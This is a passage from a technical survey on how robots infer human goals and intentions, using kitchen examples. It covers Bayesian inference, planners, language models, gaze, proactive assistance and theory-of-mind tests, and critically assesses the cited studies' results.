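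Only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so eggs, milk and a whisk, like the flour, don't help the robot tell pancakes from muffins. If the cook did all the mixing before touching a pan or a tin, the robot would still be at 50–50 halfway through the recipe. If the cook took the pan first and the flour second, the final probabilities would be the same, but the robot could tell from the first action that muffins were unlikely. Shared early steps therefore delay the inference but don't make it less accurate in the end.

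The prior also matters when there is little evidence. If this cook makes omelettes on 60% of mornings and the other two dishes on 20% each, the same two actions make pancakes 67% likely instead of 81%. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a prior in which people are more likely to adopt goals that take less effort to reach from where they are.

A robot that is helping someone can infer their goal more safely if it updates only on what the person does. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns against also updating on the robot's own actions as if they came from a plan shared with the person. A robot that did this after standing still might conclude that the person wants something that needs no help, and keep standing still.

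Step 4 is easy to calculate, but its answer is only as accurate as the likelihoods in step 2, which are harder to get right. Suppose this cook melts butter in a pan when making muffins, so the likelihood of taking a pan for muffins is 0.3 instead of 0.05. The probability of pancakes should then be 58%, and a robot using the table above would be far too confident that the cook is making pancakes.

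### Running a planner for each goal

A planner can supply likelihoods. It is a program that takes a goal and a list of available actions and searches for a short way to reach the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used planners to recognise goals. Their method keeps a goal if one of the shortest plans for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. The planner constructs these plans from descriptions of what each action does, so nobody has to write them out beforehand. But the method assumes that people never waste a step, and one unnecessary action can eliminate every candidate goal.

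The following year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal G, they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference in cost:

Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

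P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Suppose an omelette takes 8 steps, or 10 if the cook also gets out the flour and puts it back. With a difference of 2 steps and β = 1, the likelihood that a cook making an omelette gets out the flour is 12%. Pancakes and muffins require flour, so the second run finds no plan for either, and the likelihood is 1 for both. If the three dishes start out equally probable, the robot ends up assigning 47% to pancakes, 47% to muffins and 6% to an omelette, almost exactly as in the table.

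In one example, a person takes a roundabout route across a grid towards one of six places. The 2009 method would have eliminated all six. The 2010 method favours three of the wrong places at first, then narrows the possibilities as the person walks, and clearly favours the right one by the eleventh step.

As a shortcut, the formula compares only the best plan that fits the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. If there are four equally good ways to make pancakes and only one starts with the flour, the likelihood of starting with the flour should be 25%. The formula gives 50%, because the best plan that starts with the flour is as good as the best plan that doesn't.

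Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a kitchen where the goals were breakfast, lunch and dinner, and the program's only input was which objects the person took and which appliances they used. After a tenth of these actions, the right meal ranked first or tied for first 88% of the time, and from half the actions onwards it always did. The ties make this result weaker, since even with all the actions, an average of about 1.5 of the three meals shared first place.

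The method also assumes that the person knows where everything is, so it would misread Aisha's search for the milk her flatmate had moved.

Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, combined planning with the task hierarchies described earlier. They calculated the likelihood by assuming that the person picks a way of splitting the task into steps, does the available steps in a random order, and is an unknown distance through the plan when the observer looks. They tested the method on a kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 menus, many of which begin in the same way.

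| Share of actions seen | Right menu ranked first, three-stage likelihood | Right menu ranked first, likelihood from plan cost alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.3% |

Both versions are far better than guessing, which would be right about once in 1,000 times, but neither is much use in the first fifth of the meal. The more elaborate likelihood improves inference when evidence is scarce but worsens it later. The test also used simulated people who never did anything irrelevant. If someone making soup stops to pick up a plate, an older hierarchical method rules out soup, while Zhang and colleagues' equations only lower its probability. Computing the equations for such cases requires a planner that can insert unrelated actions into a recipe, and existing planners can do this only under restrictions.

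### Learning the likelihoods instead

A planner produces the most efficient way to make a dish, but people have their own ways. A robot can instead average over a bank of policies for each goal, but a full bank would be enormous, since even eight steps that can go in any order have 40,320 orderings. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* therefore samples 10,000 valid action sequences for each of 30 recipes and trains a neural network to predict the recipe from the actions. The network outputs a belief over goals, which replaces steps 2 to 4 with one quick calculation. Its prediction was correct for about 84% of the sequences it had not trained on. Those sequences came from the same simulated recipes, so this figure doesn't measure how well the network would do with a real cook who improvises.

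Inverse reinforcement learning is the natural choice when the robot doesn't know what trade-offs a person makes. The robot considers many possible utility functions, computes how someone with each one would act, and raises the probability of those that fit the person's actions. In the earlier example of the two cooks, someone with Aisha's weights on time and washing-up would use one pan 8% of the time, and someone with Ben's weights would do so 73% of the time. If the robot initially gives each set of weights a 50% probability and then sees the person use one pan, its probability for Ben's weights rises to about 90%.

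This is the same update with weights in place of dishes, and it usually assumes the same noisy rationality. A real system would consider many more than two sets of weights. It also has to account for what each action makes possible later, so it scores each action by its Q-value, the total reward someone can expect if they take that action now and act well afterwards. Computing Q-values means solving a whole planning problem for every candidate utility function, which is why inverse reinforcement learning can be very slow.

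### Does it help people?

These tests measure whether a program can name the right goal, while *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) measured whether naming it makes a human-robot team faster. The study recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error.

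Each participant directed a cartoon figure on a screen, and a robot figure worked alongside it. They had to complete five or six jobs scattered over a map as quickly as possible. Either of them could do some of the jobs alone, while others needed both of them there at once. The participant clicked on a job, the figure moved towards it, and the robot chose its own job without any communication. Everyone worked with three kinds of robot over 45 rounds:

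- The fixed robot planned the best division of work at the start and kept to it unless the plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a job.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot knew which job they had clicked on. For the other half, it had to infer the job from the figure's movement. It used the update above, with a higher likelihood for movements that brought the figure closer to a job. The figure moved along a curve that started off to one side, because on a straight path the robot would almost always have guessed correctly at once. With the curve, its best guess was wrong 27% of the time.

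The reactive robot saved 0.52 seconds per round compared with the fixed one. The predictive robot that had to infer the goal saved a further 0.47 seconds, and the one that knew the goal saved 0.69. On a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency, people rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the inferring robot 0.91 points above the reactive one. Their preference for the predictive robots also grew over the session. One reason may be that the inferring robot got in the way less often. It and the person did the same job simultaneously 9% of the time, compared with 18% for the fixed robot.

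The robot did surprisingly well given how often it guessed wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast replanning limits the damage, since the robot drops a bad guess as soon as the person's movement contradicts it. That explanation probably depends on mistakes being easy to correct. A robot on a screen that sets off towards the wrong job loses a fraction of a second, but a kitchen robot that pours milk into the wrong bowl can't undo it. The savings were also small, and participants chose only the destination, so the robot never had to interpret movements that a person had made. The study is good evidence that early inference is better than late reaction when plans are easy to change, but it provides little evidence about physical robots.

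### When the cook changes their mind

The update treats every action as evidence about one unchanging goal. Suppose the robot has watched the cook for a while and is 99.8% sure of pancakes, with 0.1% each for muffins and an omelette. The cook then decides on an omelette and takes the cheese, an action with a likelihood of 0.5 for an omelette and 0.02 for each of the other two. The robot's belief in an omelette rises only to 2.4%, because the earlier evidence, though correct when the robot collected it, still favors pancakes.

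The simplest remedy is to assume that the goal might change at any moment. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (2018), add a small probability ε of switching. Before each observation, the robot moves some of its belief from every goal to the others:

b⁻(g) = (1 − ε) × b(g) + ε × (1 − b(g)) / (n − 1)

Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, and n is the number of goals. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.1, the belief in an omelette rises to about 5% before the cook touches anything, and the cheese then raises it to 57%.

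The drawback is that the robot can never be more than 90% sure of the cook's goal before the next action, however consistently the cook behaves. The right probability for a change of goal also depends on how often the robot updates. At 0.1 per update, the robot expects a change every ten updates on average. That may be reasonable if it updates once per recipe step, but if it updated ten times a second, it would expect the cook to change dishes every second on average.

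Jain and Argall tested this on a robot arm that 12 people steered with a joystick towards objects on a table. Sometimes the person switched to another object halfway. An existing method that weighed the entire path equally tended to give the wrong object a high probability after a switch, and the new method's probabilities were significantly better in those trials. When nobody switched, the older method was right slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant. The same 12 people also watched recordings of the moving arm and guessed its target. They were right less often than the program, partly because they said "not sure" more often.

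When a person switches recipes, some of their earlier actions still count, unlike when they switch which object they're reaching for. If they change from pancakes to an omelette, the eggs and butter are still useful but the flour isn't. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to identify which actions still count. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each could belong to a known recipe. If none of them fits, it infers that the person has switched. It then drops past actions, starting with the most specialised, until the rest fit some recipe together with the newest action.

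In the breakfast example, no dish on the list uses all four ingredients: eggs, butter, flour and cheese. Flour is the most specialised of the first three, because only two dishes need it. Without the flour, the other ingredients fit an omelette, so the robot can leave the eggs out and put the flour away.

Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another. They used three kinds of simulated cook: one who never switched, one who switched once and made no mistakes, and one who switched once and made a mistake 10% of the time. An average session took 28.7 steps. When the cook switched, their system found the new goal sooner than Jain and Argall's method, made its last wrong guess earlier and wasted fewer steps. When the cook didn't switch, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through.

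It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from detecting switches, because the new system also chooses actions that push the person towards revealing ones, which Jain and Argall's method doesn't do. In the only test with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook and switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yogurt went into a glass instead of the blender, while the older method didn't infer the new goal until the last step. The system takes 2 to 5 seconds to compute each robot action. It also assumes that the person and robot take turns, that nobody repeats an action, and that every possible dish is on the list.

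### When the cook doesn't plan ahead

Many bad actions have a cause, such as a failure to plan ahead, but noisy rationality treats them as random slips. For example, a cook who wants pancakes may put the last of the milk in their coffee because they haven't yet thought about the batter. No plan then leads to pancakes, so a method that assumes people can still reach their goal will wrongly rule out pancakes.

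*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models the person as someone who searches for a plan until a randomly chosen search budget runs out, carries out the best partial plan found, and then plans again. The robot keeps a set of hypotheses, each a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, the robot gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and it extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it. The robot therefore doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

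The difference is clearest when someone turns back. Suppose the cook carries the eggs to the stove, then walks back for a whisk. If the robot assumes that people make mistakes at random, it can explain the walk back as a series of mistakes, so it learns little from it. If it assumes that people follow plans, it can learn a lot, because the cook probably went back after noticing that they needed the whisk.

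In one of the paper's puzzles, a player collects keys to reach one of three gems and can ruin their chances by using a key on the wrong door. A quarter of the way through, the new method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did so 33% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It also needed 55 minutes of computing before it could start, while the new method needed 3 seconds. The standard method's computing was still unfinished, but that explains only part of the difference in accuracy. When the researchers told it in advance which situations would come up, it still reached only 44% at the same point. Three-quarters of the way through, it reached 80%, while the new method stayed at 74%. In a small taxi puzzle with 125 possible situations, the standard method did better than the new one by the end, even without that help.

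Some of the test routes also came from the same kind of short-sighted planner that the method assumes, which gives it an advantage. The results from five real people are more convincing. Three-quarters of the way through, the method identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a spelling puzzle. In a separate pilot, eight people watched the player and guessed which gem was the goal. The method's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method. Both samples are tiny, but their results are consistent. Short-sighted planning is only one kind of human error, and the model doesn't account for someone who plans carefully from a mistaken idea of the recipe.

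### When there are too many dishes

All of these methods get slower as the list grows. For exact inference with limited planners, the work is proportional to

number of goals × search per step × number of steps

so twice as many dishes take twice as long. That would be manageable if lists stayed short, but goals that combine several choices multiply. In Ramírez and Geffner's kitchen, the fastest planner needed a little under a second for most problems with three meals. At that rate, 1,000 menus would take four or five minutes. Newer computers are faster, but *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) still considers it too expensive to call a planner after every observation in real time.

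*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes less work per goal. It uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true on the way to a goal, such as flour being in the bowl. The robot works out each dish's landmarks once and then counts how many the cook has reached. This is fast and gets more accurate as the cook progresses, but a count is a cruder measure than a likelihood. Trained networks like the one for the 30 recipes are also fast, but they need suitable training data.

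The other way to save time is to consider fewer goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this. They showed 100 participants someone spelling a word by stacking lettered blocks, and asked them to guess the word. The available letters could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the round. In their model, the observer quickly thinks of a few words that complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard any that don't fit the actions. If the tower reads "ink" and there is a loose "p", "pink" comes to mind. If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p", they probably don't want "pink", since they would have to take the "t" off.

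This model matched people's guesses slightly better than exact inference over every word, with an overlap of 0.35 compared with 0.31. The overlap between one half of the participants and the other was 0.44. The version that considered only two words at a time matched best. *NOPA* (2023) applies the same idea to a simulated home assistant, where a neural network proposes some goals and a planner rejects those that don't fit the person's actions.

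A program that considers only a shortlist of goals may leave out the right one. Zhang and colleagues shortened their list of more than 1,000 menus to the five with the shortest plans that fitted the actions, which cut the number of planner runs from over 2,000 to at most ten. The right menu was nearly always among the five once the program had seen 60% of the actions, but it was missing 78% of the time after only 20%. When it was missing, the probabilities of the five wrong menus still added up to 1, so a robot could not have told from them that it was about to help with the wrong meal.

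## Inferring a goal from speech, gaze and the scene

Most of the methods so far can only recognise goals that a designer has described in advance, as a list or a set of recipes. Language models offer a way round this, because the text they learn from covers far more dishes than anyone would list for one kitchen. Given eggs, butter and a lemon, a model may suggest lemon curd. It can also add that curd needs sugar and splits if it gets too hot, and it can interpret "I'd like something sharp on my toast", which a classical planner can't use. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can do the same from a picture of the counter.

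### From a request to a movement

Robots that use these models usually work in five steps:

1. Cameras and microphones record the person and the room, and software turns the recordings into text or labelled images.
2. A language model proposes goals that would fit.
3. The system scores each goal against what the person has said and done, and adds or drops goals as more evidence comes in.
4. A planner chooses a helpful next step.
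5. A motor policy, usually a neural network that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements, carries out that step.

To score each possible goal, some systems keep the Bayesian update and have a language model estimate the likelihoods. Others ask a model how well each goal fits the evidence. That is easier, but a score of 8 out of 10 isn't a probability, so the robot's confidence may not grow at the right rate as evidence builds up.

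As with a fixed list, the robot can't pick a goal that is missing from the proposals, so this step limits its accuracy:

P(right guess) = P(true goal proposed) × P(ranked first, if proposed)

If the proposals include the cook's dish 80% of the time, and the scoring picks it out in 90% of those cases, the robot is right 72% of the time. Better scoring could raise that to at most 80%. When the true goal is missing from the proposals, the robot may confidently help with the wrong one, as with the shortlist of menus.

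Proposing goals again after each action helps, since lemon curd becomes a more obvious guess once the cook starts grating the zest. It helps less with unusual goals. If paint is visible on the table, a model may well infer that the person is decorating Easter eggs, but if only a bowl of raw egg is visible, it will probably propose omelettes and scrambled eggs every time.

### Cooking without a list of recipes

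Ghose and colleagues published BALI, the system that handled the request for "a quick Italian dinner", in December 2025. After each action by the person, a language model summarizes the session in one sentence that covers the likely dish, the stage it has reached and the items in use. The model proposes and scores goals based on this summary, the person's words and the list of past actions. BALI may then ask a question if its uncertainty outweighs the disruption of interrupting.

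To choose an action, BALI builds a tree of what the robot and the person might do over the next few steps. A language model removes actions that make no sense at this stage, and BALI scores the rest:

S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

F_g(a) measures how strongly goal g calls for action a, and F_l(a) does the same for each preference l the person has stated. The weights w set how much each goal or preference counts. A second language model supplies the F values. BALI adds up the scores along each branch of the tree, takes the first action of the highest-scoring branch, and starts again after the person's next move.

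Suppose the cook has asked for "something sweet", and pancakes and muffins both look plausible. With every weight set to 1 and some invented scores, the first step might look like this:

| Action | Pancakes | Muffins | "Sweet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the milk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Fetch the muffin tin | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Fetch the cheese | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The robot therefore fetches the milk, as in the flour example.

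Ghose and colleagues tested BALI on 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, the cook stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made a recipe that fitted both, from a set of 30. BALI had no access to the recipes. The baselines were a language model that chose the robot's next action directly, a version that didn't use what the cook had said, and GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue alone. A mistake here is a step the recipe didn't need.

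| Method | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three | Mistakes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI identified the right dish hardly more often than GOOD did, yet it made about a third as many mistakes. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing actions that suit several plausible dishes, as with the milk. The top-three column also shows that the proposal step rarely failed in this test. Ranking the proposals was harder, but asking about two questions per session improved the ranking a lot.

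BALI made more mistakes without a list of recipes. When Ghose and colleagues gave it the 30 recipes, the mistakes it made when it didn't ask questions fell from 4.9 to 1.9 per session. When they also gave it many different ways of making each recipe, the mistakes fell to 0.1. Giving the robot a list is therefore worthwhile if the kitchen has a short menu.

The test was also open-ended only from the robot's side. The simulated cooks made ordinary dishes such as oatmeal and fruit parfait, which any language model would suggest, and they never slipped up or changed their minds. With questions, BALI's last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through the average session, which would make it right for at least 93% of the steps. That is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 75–79% over all steps, though the large drop in mistakes doesn't depend on either number.

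Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with a real robot arm. The participants used mock ingredients and said aloud what they were doing, so the robot didn't have to recognise their actions. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute. After one participant asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, the robot started blending when it should still have been fetching ingredients.

### What cameras and gaze add

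People often leave out the part of a request they think is obvious. "Could you pass me that?" is clear enough to someone who can see what the speaker is looking at. For *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 participants making 1,836 spoken requests like this in 300 household sessions, totaling about 39 hours. The participants wore glasses that filmed their view and tracked their gaze. They followed set scenarios, such as cleaning up, but phrased the requests in their own words. A human operator controlled the robot remotely, so the recordings also show how a competent robot would have responded.

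Zhang and colleagues then gave the recordings to Gemma-4-31B, an openly available vision-language model, and had it infer the task, the objects, their locations and a plan.

| Input to the model | Objects located correctly | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 20.5% | 30.3% |
| Words and robot's view | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| Words and both views | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| The same, assuming the person looks straight ahead | 71.4% | 75.1% |
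| The same, with measured gaze | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The robot's own camera helped most, adding 34 percentage points to the accuracy in locating objects. The person's view added another 16, partly because people can see things that the robot can't. Gaze added 6 or 7 more. The fourth row is a control, which shows that this last gain came from knowing where the person was looking rather than from marking the middle of the picture. But few people will wear eye-tracking glasses for everyday tasks like making breakfast, and without them accuracy would fall back to 55%.

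Adding interpretations of the person's earlier requests in the session, which the model had produced itself, to the model's input also raised the share of correct plans from 76% to 81%. For example, a request to put something back is much easier to understand if the robot has a record of fetching it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on a real robot. The best motor policy succeeded in 68% of 60 pick-and-place trials, and the best navigation model completed 81% of 32 trips. Without human intervention, the complete system fulfilled only 5 of 27 requests (19%).

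The robot's overall success rate is low partly because a request in HEIR takes three or four jobs on average, and each can fail. Suppose a request takes two trips across the room, which succeed 81% of the time, and two pick-and-place jobs, which succeed 68% of the time. If errors are independent, the robot completes all four jobs 30% of the time (0.81² × 0.68²). If it also has the right plan 78% of the time, its overall success rate is about 24%. This is close to the observed 19%, given that there were only 27 attempts. Perfect understanding would raise the estimate only to 30%, while perfect execution would raise it to 78%, so this robot would benefit far more from better execution.

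The estimate leaves out the program that decides when one job is finished and the next should begin. The best version of this program decided correctly 83% of the time on recordings, so it probably caused some of the failures as well.

A robot can understand what a person wants and still fail because the goal doesn't reach its motor policy, and such failures can look like clumsiness. *HINT* (Mei, Xu et al., 2026) describes policies that follow visual shortcuts instead of the instruction. For example, a policy that has mostly practised with apples might reach for the apple when asked for the carrot. In the HINT system, a vision-language model identifies the intended object whenever the type of movement changes, for instance from approaching an object to carrying it. A tracker then follows the object through the camera images and tints it, so the target is always marked in the motor policy's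 input. Across three tasks, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar version, this raised the rate of complete success by 19 percentage points for one motor policy and 41 for another.

### Help that nobody asked for

In HEIR, the person always speaks first. A robot that helps without being asked also has to infer whether the person wants help, and usually they don't.

*Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that reacts to changes on a table. A depth camera detects when a person has moved something and the table is still again. A vision-language model then compares pictures from before and after the change, and either plans a move or waits. For instance, if someone puts down a peeler, the robot should move the potato to the chopping board. The other tasks were completing a sum with number blocks and sorting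 fruit and vegetables onto two mats.

In 120 trials where exactly one action would help, the robot responded appropriately 95% of the time, counting the times when it asked a sensible question first. Giving it an explicit instruction made almost no difference (96%). All its failures came from the sorting task, where it sometimes chose the right item but put it in the wrong place. When the model looked at the table every two seconds instead of waiting for the person to finish, its success rate fell to 28%, because it often planned from a half-finished action.

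Liu and colleagues also ran 60 trials where the robot should have done nothing, either because no block could complete the sum or because the person put down a scoop that was no use for anything on the table. The robot moved something anyway in 23% of these trials. The rate was 50% with an explicit instruction and 40% with a vague one, perhaps because an instruction to move the right block implies that there is one.

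One rule in the system may make this worse. Once the model has chosen the same object three times in a row, the system ends its reasoning and no longer lets it wait. A model that keeps choosing the nearest potato therefore has to move it. However, removing the rule lowered the success rate in the main test to 76%.

An error rate of 23% matters more in a home than in the experiment, because most things people do at a table don't require help. Suppose only 10 in 100 do. The robot would help properly with 9 or 10 of those, but it would also act in about 21 of the 90 cases where no help was needed, so roughly two-thirds of its actions would be unwanted. Liu and colleagues chose cases that were likely to make the robot act, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. Even at 5%, about a third of its actions would be unwanted.

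When the scene alone doesn't show what a person wants, a robot can draw on what it has learned of that person's routine. For example, someone who gets out a mug may want coffee or hot water for tea. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave their robot a written memory that divides a routine into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. Each phase has its own rules, such as bringing the milk when the person pours cereal. Once a second, a vision-language model uses the memory and the latest images to pick one of six jobs or none. At the end of each day, the same model rewrites the memory based on the day's video.

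They tested the predictions on recordings of one person having breakfast at a desk on five days. The table gives the results for the fifth day, and its first column is an average over the six jobs. The comparison system that reacts to changes is based on an earlier version of the tabletop robot, which Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) described in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*.

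| System | Right job predicted when help was due | Help predicted when none was due |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to changes, no memory | 2% | 1% |
| Vision-language model, no memory | 25% | 15% |
| Memory as a plain list of rules | 42% | 27% |
| Memory divided into phases | 62% | 26% |

On the first day, the phased memory had scored 19% and 10%, so experience made the robot both more helpful and more intrusive. By the fifth day, it would have tried to help during about 31 of the 118 seconds in which the person needed nothing. Lee and colleagues attribute many of these errors to moments when the person briefly handled an object without taking the usual next step. The plain list gave about as many false alarms but much less help, which suggests that knowing the phase of the routine is useful. For example, if the robot sees an empty bowl, it should bring cereal if the person hasn't eaten breakfast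 yet and clear the table if they have.

The memory can also mislead the robot when the routine changes. When the researchers switched to recordings in which the person took vitamins instead of eating cereal, the robot did worse on the first day than a model with no memory. One nightly update largely fixed this. Carrying out the jobs was again a separate problem. In ten attempts at each, the robot delivered the cereal nine times but the milk only three times.

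Reacting to changes worked 95% of the time on Liu and colleagues' table but only 2% of the time here. The later version uses a different method to detect changes and a larger model, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. A peeler next to a potato shows what should happen next, while a person pouring cereal may or may not want milk. Neither study's error rates measure how much the unwanted help would bother people. Bringing the cereal too early is a small nuisance, but a person would have good reason to switch off a robot that cleared away a bowl they were still eating from.

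### Whether language models have a theory of mind

A robot that relies on a language model to interpret people also relies on it to track what they know. Aisha's search for the milk made sense only to an observer who realised she hadn't seen her flatmate move it. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know theory of mind, and researchers disagree about whether language models have it or only reproduce answers to well-known tests.

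Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) make the sceptical case in robotics in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 20 situations in which a person watches a robot, and had GPT-4 judge how the robot's behaviour would look to that person. In one, the robot can take a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and steps left, and GPT-4 has to judge whether an observer could tell where it is going. On questions like this, GPT-4 did about as well as the 100 people who took the same test online.

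Verma and colleagues then changed the situations in ways that shouldn't confuse anyone who understood them. When they added irrelevant information, such as a label on the robot that the observer couldn't use, GPT-4's accuracy dropped for all four types of behaviour they studied. They also added a sentence saying the observer couldn't see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. Twenty people watched a video version of the block situation, and 75% answered correctly when the robot was blurred out. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images got the question wrong even though it reported that it couldn't see the robot.

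A third test repeated each question ten times, and GPT-4 kept changing its answer. This is weaker evidence because the highlighted results come from the highest randomness setting. The test with the unseen robot is much stronger evidence, since it required only one inference about what the observer could know, and GPT-4 almost never made it.

Later models do much better on this kind of test. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers wrote new stories so that the models couldn't have memorised them, and used seven kinds of change based on those that had made GPT-3 fail. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake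 would believe the box held shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across all the stories, Claude scored 71% with reasoning and 50% without.

Almost all the remaining errors came from two of the seven kinds of change. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude treated this as a standard false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the twist is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Someone who did would presumably notice that the flower is in plain view on the suitcase. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

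That distinction matters less for a household robot than the kind of mistake, because the robot needs to judge correctly what a person can see from the doorway. It can calculate lines of sight from its own map of the room instead of relying on a language model, much as Leonardo added to its model of each person's beliefs only what that person could see.

Answering a question about someone's beliefs is also easier than using those beliefs at the right moment. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with seven models in a simulated household, where each agent knew different things and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly, but no model completed any task in all three attempts. In a sample of the failures, 93% came from poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner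 needed.

That comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares an average over single answers with success three times in a row. In single attempts, Gemini-Pro completed 7% of the hard tasks and answered 63% of the questions. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Flash did better at acting than answering, completing 43% of the tasks and answering 28% of the questions. The researchers generated the hard tasks largely from examples that models such as GPT-5.4, one of the seven tested, had failed to complete, which helps explain why acting looks so much worse than answering on those tasks. The partners were also other AI agents, and people might have been better at asking for what they needed.

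Reasoning models from 2025 pass most of the altered stories, and newer models may pass the rest, so the newer results don't support Verma and colleagues' conclusion that language models have no theory of mind at all. But testing with stories and AI partners is a poor substitute for testing with a person in a kitchen, and even the good results aren't reliable enough for a robot that acts on them all day. Designers can reduce the risk by storing each person's beliefs separately from the facts, as the best system in *MindHelper* did, and using the language model to suggest what someone with those beliefs might want.

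## Predicting how people respond to the robot

People's actions depend partly on what the robot does, so a robot can mispredict them even if it knows exactly what they want. Suppose drivers slow down 99% of the time when a car merges in front of them, and 5% of the time when it stays in its own lane. If a robot car learned from recordings in which a car merged a tenth of the time, drivers slowed down in about 14% of those recordings. A forecast of 14% fits the recordings well overall, but it is much too low if the robot car merges and too high if it stays in its lane.

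The car needs a separate prediction for each plan it considers. If U_R is the robot's whole planned sequence of actions and U_H is the person's, the car needs P(U_H | x, U_R) rather than the forecast above, P(U_H | x). Roboticists have several ways to get this prediction, which differ in how rationally they assume people act.

### Obstacles and collaborators

The crudest model treats people as moving obstacles. It works in a quiet hallway, but in a crowd it leads to the "freezing robot problem", which the roboticists Trautman and Krause described in 2010. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* explains that above a certain crowd density, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

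Uncertainty is part of the cause. If someone walks at 1.3 metres per second and the robot knows their direction only to within 20 degrees either way, after three seconds they could be anywhere in a band about 2.7 metres wide. A few of these bands fill a corridor. Better forecasts would narrow them, but *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that even perfect forecasts of each person's path would not solve the problem. If people are coming towards a robot 60 cm wide with gaps of 50 cm between them, the robot cannot get through on their present paths. But if it kept going, the people on either side would each shift by 5 cm and let it pass. A planner can use that gap only if it models how people make room.

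At the other extreme, the robot can assume that the person wants exactly what it wants and will carry out their half of the best joint plan:

(U_R\*, U_H\*) = the pair of plans that maximises R_R(x, U_R, U_H)

This makes planning easy, because the robot can plan as if it controlled the person's actions too. But people depart from the joint plan almost at once. According to Dragan, they may want something slightly different, not know that the robot shares their aim, or plan imperfectly. The robot can adjust by making a new joint plan after every step. The reactive robot in the study by Liu and colleagues did this, and people finished the jobs significantly faster with it than with a robot that kept to its first plan. However, replanning corrects the robot's mistake only after the person has done something unexpected. A robot that can predict the errors people tend to make can avoid some of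 these mistakes.

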